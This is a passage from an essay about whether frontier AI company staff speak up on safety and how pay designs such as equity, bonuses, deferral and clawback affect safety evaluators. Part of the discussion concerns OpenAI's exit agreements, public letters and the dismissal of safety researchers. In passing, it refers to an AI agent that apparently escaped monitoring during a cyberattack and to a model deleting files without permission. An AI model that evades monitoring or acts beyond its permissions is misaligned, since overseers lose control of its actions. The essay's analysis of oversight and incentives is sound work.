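Robinson accepts that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error. He objects, in a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny quotes, that the method "guarantees periodic failures" and that these grow as the systems become more capable. Losing ten files a day is an acceptable way to find a flaw if customers have backups and the company fixes it within a week. It isn't acceptable to find a flaw by letting it help someone make a weapon, because withdrawing the model doesn't undo the harm. The argument for launching early to learn from mistakes is therefore stronger for a flattering chatbot than for a model that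 might do something irreversible, and an evaluator can't always tell before the launch which of the two she is testing.

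## Have AI company staff stayed silent or spoken out?

Since 2024, staff at frontier AI companies have resigned publicly, signed open letters, complained to a regulator and talked to reporters. A few risked or gave up equity to do so. In the earliest of these disputes, OpenAI had made silence a condition of keeping equity.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose equity that had already vested. The paperwork they signed when they joined let OpenAI cancel their equity if they didn't sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue, so a new recruit had little reason to object. But the document OpenAI gave departing staff also required them to promise never to disparage the company, and never to reveal that promise.

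OpenAI also had leverage over former staff because it could exclude them from its tender offers, the only way they could sell their units. Someone who refused to sign but kept her units might still have been unable to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders to handle very powerful AI responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, although this put his vested equity at risk. When the terms became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he hadn't known about them and that the company had never taken vested equity from anyone for refusing to sign. OpenAI promised not to take it in future.

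The threat could have silenced people even if OpenAI never carried it out, because those who signed to protect their equity kept it and stayed quiet. Altman's statement, even if accurate, is therefore weak evidence of how many people kept quiet. Before May 2024, outsiders also couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

The agreements applied to departing employees, so they mainly discouraged public criticism by former staff. An evaluator could still have raised a bad test result at work. But if she had lost her job over it, she would have had to choose between speaking about it publicly and keeping equity she had already earned.

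Kokotajlo also described pressure unrelated to equity. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. If he was right, changing the exit agreements would not have solved this problem.

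In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other people signed an open letter called "Right to Warn". VentureBeat reported that 11 of the signatories were current or former OpenAI researchers, and that the other two were a current and a former Google DeepMind employee. The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles, the first of which was that companies should not ban criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested financial benefits. They also wanted staff to be able to raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024).

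The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, while most of the former employees who signed gave their names. The current employees had jobs and probably unvested equity to lose, which fits the idea that money discourages people from speaking. But they may also have wanted to avoid trouble with colleagues, and four people are too few to separate these motives.

Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that summer, alleging that the company's employee agreements could discourage people from going to regulators. Whistleblowers Blog reported that five senators, led by Brian Schatz, then asked Altman about these agreements and about claims that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, the senators asked whether OpenAI itself had the strict rules against retaliation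 and the whistleblower channels that it required of its suppliers.

### A letter that executives signed too

Staff continued to resign publicly after OpenAI changed its agreements. Tech Brew counted at least four senior people who did so at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, for varying reasons. Far more people signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all employed at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later.

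The open letter's signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that they included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI issued its own statement of support, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

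An employee who signed was therefore agreeing with some of the most powerful people in the industry. She was also one of more than a thousand signers, so she was hard to single out. Signing put little of her equity at risk, because a slowdown might have lowered its value but her signature hardly changed the chance of one. The letter shows that many staff would publicly support slowing AI under some conditions, but it is weak evidence that they would oppose their own manager over a particular launch.

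We also can't infer much from the missing names. OpenAI and Anthropic alone employ more than 9,000 people, so even if all the original signatories had worked at these two companies, about seven in eight employees there would not have signed. Some of them probably disagreed with the letter, and others do jobs unrelated to AI research.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress about the Hugging Face attack. It says that two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

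The members of Congress took this from The New York Times, so Constantin's account is third-hand. If it is accurate, fear of losing money didn't stop these two employees from reporting the problem to people with the power to fix it, but the schedule took priority. The account would also support California's allegation that OpenAI ignored signs of danger, although a general warning about monitoring is different from a sign that a particular agent has escaped.

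### Two months before vesting

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. In a post that received more than 115 million views, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that his equity would have started to vest after six months. He gave up all of it by leaving before then.

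The size of his grant isn't public. If it had been $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, he could have waited two more months, owned $500,000 of it, and then resigned and published the same post. The vesting date would also have fallen close to Anthropic's stock market listing, so he may have given up shares he could soon have sold.

Coxon told Mills he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the equity made his warning more credible, since nobody could say he was promoting the company's technology to make money. Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with vested stock.

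But Coxon's case is a poor test of whether money keeps people quiet, because he had previously worked at OpenAI and still owned equity there. He may have been able to afford the loss better than a colleague whose savings were all in Anthropic. His OpenAI equity also gave him a financial interest in an Anthropic competitor, although a warning about the whole industry could reduce the value of both companies.

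Coxon's concern was also about the future, unlike that of an evaluator with a bad test result. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that paranoia about OpenAI and China, which sometimes seemed excessive, helped people justify pressing ahead. Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Coxon publicly blasted Anthropic's safety practices, which goes further than what he told Mills.

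Several people who still worked at Anthropic endorsed his concerns, according to Curi. They probably had more equity at stake than he did, since they hadn't left, and there are no reports that Anthropic punished them. Their support is better evidence than his resignation that employees can criticise the direction of their industry and keep their jobs, but it doesn't show that they could have published evidence against an Anthropic model.

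### The October dismissals

Three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had invited to examine the attack. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. In their joint letter, the three credited her with coining "pacing" as the July petition used it.

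All three deny wrongdoing. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he never shared the company's intellectual property. Korbak says a manager told him, with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job."

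Wang says that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it hadn't. In their letter, the three researchers also denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to the press. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

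OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The research leader also strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside safety evaluators and preserving people's ability to monitor what models are doing.

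Nobody disputes that the three researchers worked on safety, that two of them had helped investigate a serious failure of OpenAI's systems, or that Korbak's work involved regular contact with METR. People disagree about whether the three broke the rules and whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR in its response to Fortune. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that some of it involved that work.

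OpenAI had legitimate reasons to protect its secrets. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information under investigation concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A leak that helped someone steal a dangerous model could do more harm than the problem the researchers wanted to discuss. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge whether anything the researchers shared carried that risk.

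On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman. Their letter, as Constantin describes it, says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, which had examined the Hugging Face attack with METR. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but people also use them for ordinary privacy, so the setting alone doesn't prove misconduct. The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November.

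None of these accounts includes the amount of equity the three lost. But their former colleagues would have known that dismissal normally means losing all unvested equity, so some may have become warier of speaking frankly with outside evaluators.

The dismissals could make colleagues more reluctant to speak even if OpenAI was right about all three. Colleagues respond to what they think happened, and the company hasn't explained exactly which conduct was forbidden. An employee who doesn't know what is forbidden may stop having conversations that OpenAI would have allowed. A fuller explanation might reassure her, though an employer can have good legal reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal.

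The three wrote that the firings had made current employees "afraid to speak". They may well have known, since they were in touch with former colleagues, but they also had an interest in saying so. No published figures compare how often OpenAI's staff raised concerns before and after the dismissals. David Robinson's resignation essay, published two days after the first reports, shows that the dismissals didn't stop all public criticism, though he was leaving anyway.

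### Anonymous warnings in November

By late November, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some people at the companies thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

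Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed out that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

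If more than two dozen people know about these debates, staff are evidently not silent inside the companies. They were more careful outside, since Mills doesn't name the researchers she quotes. Companies often forbid staff to talk to the press without permission, so anonymity doesn't prove that they feared losing equity in particular. Their complaint about money concerned executives' motives, and none of them is reported as saying that a bonus or a vesting date kept them from raising a problem.

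The dispute about releases is unusual because both sides can see how much money is involved. A company that keeps its best model internal gives up sales. Its employees own part of the company, so those who want to hold the model back are arguing against their own short-term financial interest, unless they think a disaster would cost the company more.

### Fear or bargaining power?

The October dismissals fit the view that employees keep quiet because they can lose their jobs and equity for speaking up. But Curi's report for Axios, published the day after news of the dismissals broke, describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives, influence company policy and complicate negotiations with the US government.

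Highly specialised AI researchers have power because they are scarce and companies can't build better models without them. Curi adds that top researchers also get favourable vesting schedules and considerable freedom to post their opinions online. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers.

There are some signs that speaking out has had an effect. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. The company later supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

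An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, saying that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately determines its policies. Executives were also responding to a public backlash and to safety incidents, and some decided that shaping regulation would be easier than preventing it. OpenAI might have supported the same bills without any pressure from researchers. The timing fits all of these explanations.

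Even if the researchers did change these decisions, the decisions were about politics, and executives can change those without delaying a product. An evaluator who requests a delay four days before release asks the company to give up more, and she may be easier to replace than the researchers Curi describes. The two employees who warned about monitoring made this kind of request, and according to Casar's letter, they did not get what they asked for.

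Fear and bargaining power can also exist in the same company, or in the same person. A researcher with a generous offer from a competitor can threaten to leave, which gives executives a reason to listen. The threat is less believable if she has a lot of unvested equity that the competitor won't replace. The pay that companies use to keep scarce researchers therefore reduces the bargaining power those researchers get from being scarce. Favourable vesting has the opposite effect, because staff who own more of their equity lose less money by leaving.

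Signing a collective letter is safer than reporting a concern alone. OpenAI could dismiss three people without much effect on its research, but no company could dismiss a thousand of its best staff. However, usually only a few people notice a flaw in a model at first, and they can't organise a petition about it without disclosing confidential test results.

On balance, the evidence supports Curi's view better for general debates about AI policy than for particular safety concerns. A thousand people can say that AI may need to slow down, but far less is known about what happens when a single employee says that her company's next model should not be released.

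### The people nobody hears from

All of these cases have a selection problem. Reporters write about people who speak out, so those who stay quiet don't appear in the record, and the cases are not a fair sample of everyone who had a concern.

Suppose that 50 people at a company had a serious safety concern in 2024 and 10 of them spoke out, while in 2026, 600 had one and 30 spoke out. The number of public critics would have tripled, but the proportion of concerned employees who stayed quiet would have risen from 80 to 95 per cent. Newspaper readers would see only those who spoke out, and might conclude that employees had become more willing to do so.

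The selection also distorts what these cases show about the influence of money. People who speak out are likely those who care least about losing equity or can best afford to lose it. Interviews with Kokotajlo and Coxon might suggest that equity hardly influences anyone. Colleagues who decided they couldn't afford to resign would say otherwise, but nobody has a reason to write about them.

If an evaluator finds a serious flaw, her manager delays the release and the team fixes it, the public will probably never hear about it. News stories therefore leave out many of the cases in which companies listened, as well as those in which staff kept quiet. We can't infer how companies usually respond from the proportion of published cases that ended badly.

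Coxon said that employees still at the companies were privately frightened, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at frontier companies off the record. According to Qureshi's summary of her findings, they acknowledge the risks but keep building, for several reasons. Off-the-record interviews can reach people who would never write a public letter, but they can't show how common a view is. Frightened employees also haven't necessarily stayed silent, since they may have told their managers everything they know.

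*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing equity or vesting. If the 40 per cent includes only those who had stayed silent, about a third of everyone surveyed had kept quiet at least partly because of equity.

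These figures are weak evidence. A marketing agency, Movchan, ran the survey, and Mousicos doesn't say how many people answered or how the agency found them. People with a grievance may have been more likely to take part. "AI workers" could include many who have never worked at a frontier company. The question also covered concerns about a product's capability or accuracy, so someone who stayed silent about an exaggerated sales claim would count among the 82 per cent. The survey is a reason to investigate equity further, but not a sound basis for estimating how many safety concerns OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff have withheld.

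In a better survey, an outside body would put the same anonymous questions to staff at every frontier company. It would ask whether they had noticed a serious problem in the past year, whether they had reported it, what happened next, and roughly how much unvested equity they held. Boeing's survey of its certification staff shows that a company can collect some of this information, though employees might answer an outsider more honestly. AIWI's planned survey of AI insiders could also supply some of it.

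Companies could also publish how many safety concerns staff raise internally, how many led to a change and how many of the people who raised them were still employed a year later. Senators asked for some of this information in 2024, and House Democrats did in 2026. A rise in reports could mean either that models had become more dangerous or that staff had become less afraid. Investigators could avoid this ambiguity by starting from known incidents and asking in confidence who had noticed the problem beforehand and whether they had told anyone. Before the Hugging Face attack, at least two employees had apparently warned executives about the monitoring.

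Vesting dates offer a more direct test of whether equity keeps people quiet. By Coxon's account, Anthropic employees own none of their equity until they complete six months, when part of it vests. With the hypothetical $4 million grant, an employee dismissed the day before that date would lose $500,000 more than one dismissed the day after. An employee would know about as much about the company's models on either day, so if reports of safety concerns jumped just after employees passed the date, the equity would be the most likely reason. OpenAI abolished its waiting period in December 2025, so any similar jump in its records should be absent among people who joined later.

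## Which pay designs protect attention to safety?

OpenAI changed one term of its employees' pay when it abolished its waiting period for equity. Employers in banking, aircraft manufacturing and software have made larger changes, some meant to protect safety. No AI company appears to have published a test of how any of these changes affects its evaluators, so this section's conclusions about evaluators are mostly inference.

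### More salary and a smaller bonus

If evaluators earn nothing extra for an on-time launch, they don't lose a bonus by asking for a delay. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a flat salary is the best choice when safety work is valuable enough and nobody can measure it. A company can therefore pay flat salaries without first inventing a measure of safety.

The Indian experiment by Cole, Kanz and Klapper compared weak and strong bonuses. The researchers used real past applications, so they already knew which borrowers had repaid, and gave them to 206 loan officers. The mildest plan paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for rejecting an application. A volume plan rewarded every approval. The strictest plan rewarded officers for loans that were repaid and charged them for loans that defaulted.

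Officers on the mild plan approved about 71 per cent of applications. The volume plan raised approvals by about 8 percentage points and lowered the profit per loan by up to 5 per cent of the typical loan's size. Officers on the strict plan were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan, but they approved almost as many loans overall.

Weakening a bonus for volume therefore avoids much of its harm, but a strong bonus for good decisions worked even better. The researchers could pay that bonus because they knew how every loan had turned out. An AI company has to decide whether to release a model before knowing how the model will turn out, so it can't copy that bonus.

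The experiment also suggests that asking evaluators for a separate, confidential opinion won't undo the effect of a bad bonus. Officers rated loans as less risky when their pay favoured approval, even though they knew that the ratings didn't affect their pay and that the staff running the experiment would not review them.

Britain removed its cap on bankers' bonuses in 2023. Its regulators want banks to reverse a shift from bonuses to fixed pay, because a bank can cut a bonus more quickly when someone is at fault (Prudential Regulation Authority, 2025). This argument is stronger for people who take risks than for people who check them, because an employer that can quickly cut an evaluator's pay can also use that power to punish her.

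A company could also abolish launch bonuses and reward launches in other ways, such as promotion or a larger equity grant the next year. Stock awards average $1.5 million at OpenAI, so a change that covered only cash bonuses might make little difference.

### Who sets the evaluator's pay?

Banking rules in Britain and the European Union require banks to pay risk and compliance staff for meeting the goals of their own jobs, regardless of how the business they check performs. A risk officer's pay therefore doesn't fall if blocking a profitable trade gives the traders a worse year.

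These rules separate a risk officer's pay from the traders' results but not from the bank's. Britain's pay rules cover chief risk officers, and the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), a policy statement on bankers' pay, still requires at least half of a bonus to be in shares or similar instruments. A chief risk officer with a bonus therefore has a stake in the bank's share price. An AI company that copied the banks would protect an evaluator from the manager of the product she tests, but she would still own equity in the company.

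Even this limited separation can be hard, as Boeing's experience shows. The company reorganised the management of the engineers who check its aircraft for the FAA, partly separating them from the managers whose work they check. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024, gives the findings of an expert panel that Congress had ordered to review Boeing's safety management. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and examined seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

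The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. An engineer's company supervisor, who had authority over her pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of her certification work. Some engineers said they hardly dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Others said their assignments had changed, without their asking, after someone raised a concern about interference.

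Boeing gave the panel no figures on whether its reforms had worked. The panel relied mainly on what employees said, so its evidence can't show how often managers retaliated. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including one to consider removing company supervisors from the audit.

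If evaluators' pay were kept separate from the launch, nobody responsible for the launch could rate an evaluator who had a bad result four days before release, set her next equity grant or put her on a list for dismissal. The company would need someone who could judge the quality of her tests, but it wouldn't need a measure of how safe its models are. It could also check for quiet retaliation by comparing the later ratings and assignments of evaluators who had asked for delays with those of other evaluators. With only a few dozen evaluators, though, the comparison would detect only large differences.

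Separation can also discourage useful discussion. The Boeing panel heard that some engineers hesitated to discuss compliance with the people who checked it, because an argument might look like interference. At an AI company, the same caution could delay finding flaws that evaluators and developers would have found together months before a launch.

### Cash instead of equity for evaluators

A company could reduce the conflict of interest that equity creates by paying its evaluators entirely in cash. The closest precedent is probably OpenAI's special awards of August 2025, which recipients, including safety staff, could take in cash. That option applied only to the special awards and did not change the recipients' other equity.

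How much this would help depends on the terms. The engineer from the earlier example has $4 million in vested shares and $6 million in unvested shares. Suppose the company replaces the unvested shares with $6 million in cash, paid over three years. Raising her concern would lower the company's value by 1 per cent and increase her risk of dismissal by five percentage points.

| Her pay | Loss from the fall in value | Expected loss from dismissal |
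|---|---|---|
| Equity, as before | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Cash instalments that stop if she leaves | $40,000 | $300,000 |
| The same, after she sells her vested shares | $0 | $300,000 |
| The same, with one year of instalments guaranteed after dismissal | $0 | $200,000 |
| The same, with all instalments guaranteed after dismissal | $0 | $0 |

Paying an engineer in cash removes only the smaller loss. The larger one is the pay she loses if she is dismissed. To remove it, the company has to promise to keep paying her after it dismisses her, which also weakens her reason to stay. The company would probably make an exception for misconduct, so whether she got the money would depend on the outcome of any dispute over why it dismissed her. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October would have gained little from a guarantee with that exception unless they could disprove the company's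 account.

Equity makes an evaluator less likely to raise a concern, but it can make her warning more credible if she does. If she owns shares and still asks for a delay, colleagues can see that she is giving up money. In a well-run company this shouldn't matter, because managers would respond to the test result in a way they had agreed beforehand. Most companies are probably not that well run, so the added credibility is some reason to give her equity, though it helps only when she speaks up.

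Another objection is that evaluators on a separate pay plan could come to look like a rival group. People may accept an expensive delay more readily from evaluators who are paid like everyone else and seem like ordinary colleagues. This is plausible, given how much the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues relied on relationships with product teams. However, a shared financial interest in the launch could make evaluators too sympathetic to the people they check.

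The cost is modest if the plan covers few people. If OpenAI had 50 evaluators and paid each $1.5 million in cash instead of stock, it would spend $75 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of the value of its stock awards to all staff. But it would have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Engineers who notice flaws while doing other work would keep their equity, as would the executives who make the final decision. People would also find it harder to move between evaluation and other research if each move changed how they were paid.

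The plan is easy to undermine. An engineer who becomes an evaluator may already own millions of dollars of the company's shares, and any evaluator can buy shares if the company is listed. A company that adopted the plan would therefore need rules about what evaluators may own as well as how it pays them.

### Paying later, and taking pay back

Deferral and clawback both need evidence of harm after the event, which is easier to obtain than a measure of safety before a release.

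In October 2025, British regulators loosened the rules that make banks defer senior staff's bonuses. Some senior managers had waited up to eight years to receive a full bonus, including a period when they could not sell the shares. The minimum is now four years. The Prudential Regulation Authority based this partly on its own analysis, which found that about 70 per cent of the bad outcomes of bankers' decisions came to light within four years, but fewer than half within three.

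Banks must now defer 40 per cent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 per cent of the rest. On a £1 million bonus, they must defer £468,000, down from £600,000. If the bank pays the deferred part in four equal yearly instalments, the banker has received £766,000 two years after the award. By then, the decisions that earned the bonus are at most about three years old, and typically fewer than half of the bad ones have come to light. The bank can still freeze later instalments during an investigation, or claw money back.

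The PRA's analysis concerns when problems surface. It doesn't establish that deferral makes bankers more careful, and the experiment by Cole and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it does. In some sessions, officers had to pay 3 rupees to open most sections of a loan file, so the number they opened measured their effort. Officers on the strict plan who received their bonus immediately opened about 1.2 more sections per file than officers on the mild plan. Those who received the same bonus 90 days later opened about 0.5 fewer than officers on the mild plan.

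Delaying payment eliminated the benefit of a well-designed bonus and may also have reduced the harm from a badly designed one. Loan officers on the volume plan approved about as many loans when they were paid later, but the loans were more profitable. Cole and colleagues treat the volume-plan result as only suggestive.

Neither result fully tests deferral as banks use it. The experiment measured deferral's main drawback, weaker motivation, but not its main benefit, time to discover mistakes, because the researchers already knew how each loan had turned out.

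Cole and colleagues also tested something like a clawback. Officers received 200 rupees (about $4.50) at the start of a session and could lose it by approving bad loans. They seemed to put in more effort, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the effect on profits was modest. An AI executive with millions of dollars at risk might respond more strongly.

At an AI company, deferring bonuses makes more sense for the manager who approves a launch than for the evaluator. A manager with a deferred bonus would have to consider whether the model might cause harm after the launch. But if the evaluator's bonus is paid over four years and stops when she leaves, she would lose another large sum if dismissed, on top of her unvested equity.

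Clawback could still backfire, depending on its conditions. If a manager loses his bonus only when he knew about a flaw, he has a reason to avoid learning about it, and an evaluator's report puts his bonus at risk. If he loses it whenever serious harm occurs, he has no such reason, but he may be punished for bad luck. It might be better to base clawback on whether the company ran the tests its evaluators asked for. An evaluator who finds a mistake in her own earlier work should also be able to report it without losing pay, or clawback will encourage her to hide it.

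### Safety in everyone's bonus

Boeing and Microsoft both made safety or security a factor in pay in 2024, after serious failures. Their plans covered far more people than a scheme for evaluators would.

In January 2024, part of the body of a Boeing 737 came off in flight. Until then, financial results had determined 75 per cent of the bonus score for Boeing's commercial aircraft business. Fortune (2024) reported that operational targets would now determine 60 per cent of staff bonuses in that business. Boeing said these targets would concern only safety and quality.

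*How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (Dunshee, 2024) quotes Boeing's safety and quality targets from a company filing. They included reducing rework and "traveled work", meaning jobs that staff finish after an aircraft has moved on from the right place on the production line. They also included delivering 737 MAX aircraft built before 2023 and lowering the employee injury rate. So one target rewarded deliveries, and another resembled the injury rate that had misled BP before the Texas City explosion.

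Boeing executives would also lose a quarter of certain share awards if the company didn't complete two safety tasks by the end of 2024, and all of those awards if it didn't complete them by the end of 2025. One task was to survey employees about the company's safety system. The other was to set limits on when an aircraft could move along the production line without a safety assessment. Good financial results can't make up for missing a condition like this, as they can for missing a target with a percentage weight. But the condition rewards finishing a task, whether or not that makes aircraft safer.

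Boeing's commercial aircraft business scored zero for its 2024 bonus, according to the company's *2025 Investor Update* (2025). Boeing then dropped the 60 per cent weighting after one year. For 2025 it introduced one score for the whole company, based 80 per cent on financial results and 20 per cent on operations, which covered both safety and progress on the business plan. Boeing said the single score would unite its workforce.

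Boeing's 2025 bonus paid 131 per cent of target. The company's *2026 Investor Update* (2026) attributes 116 of those points to financial results and 15 to safety and operations. If Boeing had scored nothing for safety and operations, staff would still have received more than their target bonus.

Quality improved, by Boeing's own figures. Rework on the 737 and 787 fell by 30 per cent in 2025, and traveled work on 737s leaving the factory had fallen by 75 per cent since March 2024. But Boeing also added training and inspections, and the FAA was limiting 737 MAX production. Some of the improvement came after Boeing had sharply reduced the weight of safety in the bonus, so pay was probably not the main cause.

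After hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft announced in *Security above all else* (2024) that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones. Later that year, *Securing our future* (2024) said that security was now a core priority for every employee and would be part of performance reviews. Reviews influence bonuses, but GeekWire reported that Microsoft didn't say how much the change could affect anyone's pay.

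Even the executives' results reveal little about security. According to Fintool's *Judson Althoff*, a profile of one senior executive, half of his cash bonus for the 2025 financial year depended on a combined assessment of security, products, customers and culture. He received 157 per cent of target for that half, but good results in the other areas could presumably make up for a poor one on security.

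Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reported that engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points since early 2024 and that 95 per cent of employees had completed training on AI-powered attacks. *Securing our future* (2026) reported that more than 99 per cent of full-time staff had completed another mandatory course by July 2026. These figures measure attitudes and course completion, and they don't establish that engineers found more flaws or reported them sooner, or that the new reviews caused any change.

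Microsoft, which builds AI models as well as other software, has published a security criterion for pay. Security overlaps with AI safety but doesn't cover whether a model pursues the right goals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published an equivalent for their technical staff, though they may use one internally.

A safety criterion in the evaluator's performance review could help or harm her, depending on its wording. "Completes safety evaluations on schedule" would penalise her for rewriting the tests four days before a release, whereas "Finds out whether our test results can be trusted" would reward her if the reviewer agreed that she had done so. A company-wide safety score would require a way to measure how safe the company's models are. Without one, the company would probably count something easier, such as finished tests or completed staff training.

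### Paying for good findings

An employer can also reward people for finding hazards. A 2018 opinion article published by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, recommends rewarding near-miss reports and safety suggestions instead of low injury counts. The article reports no results, but Hinze's study of construction firms, mentioned earlier, found that rewards for safe behaviour such as reporting hazards reduced injuries.

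Levitt and Snyder's theory supports paying something for a warning, though less than for a success. The mild plan in the Indian experiment had this structure, and officers on it approved more profitable loans than officers on the volume plan. The two plans also differed in other ways, so the payment for rejecting a loan may explain only part of the difference.

The most obvious way to exploit a scheme that pays for each safety report is to submit many trivial ones. At $1,000 per report, an engineer who writes ten minor reports in a week earns ten times as much in bonuses as a colleague who spends the week confirming one serious flaw. Two colleagues could also collude, with one leaving a flaw in place for the other to report.

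Judging reports on quality solves the first problem. Evaluators from another team could rerun the rewritten tasks, confirm that the model deletes files without permission, and decide how much the result weakens the safety report. They should base the award on the evidence, not on whether the launch was delayed, because rewarding delays would give an evaluator a reason to exaggerate. They should also pay for a well-supported warning even if the problem later turns out to be harmless.

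This design requires less knowledge than a safety score for everyone, because judging one finding is much easier than measuring how safe a whole model is. The award also pays evaluators for tests nobody asked them to run, so it addresses the form of suppression in which people never look for problems.

An award does much less to reduce fear, because $20,000 would be small beside an expected loss of $300,000 from a higher risk of dismissal. A company could offer far more, as some whistleblower laws do, but very large awards would encourage people to work alone and keep their findings secret until they could claim the credit. Paying evaluators only for proven findings, with no salary, would be even worse, because few people could afford to take the job and those who did would depend entirely on the people judging their findings.

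### Can one company do this alone?

The main objection to these designs is that engineers can leave. If one company replaces equity with cash, or makes staff wait longer for bonuses, its competitors can offer better terms. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts this, and Britain's regulators faced a similar problem. Their deferral rules applied to all the large banks in the country, but banks in other countries had easier rules. The PRA cut the deferral period partly to help banks attract and retain talent.

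Paying the same amount in cash doesn't fully answer the objection. An engineer who expects the company's shares to rise tenfold won't accept the shares' present value in cash, and the recent history of Anthropic's share price would make that expectation seem reasonable. A company that offered only cash would tend to lose the people most optimistic about its future. That could be a serious loss among product engineers, but it might be an advantage among evaluators, because the company needs evaluators who can imagine that the model has a problem.

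Boeing had introduced incentive pay to attract and keep its certification engineers, but the FAA's expert panel still heard that experienced people were leaving and that nobody was replacing them. An AI evaluation team with few experienced members would miss flaws too, however independent it was.

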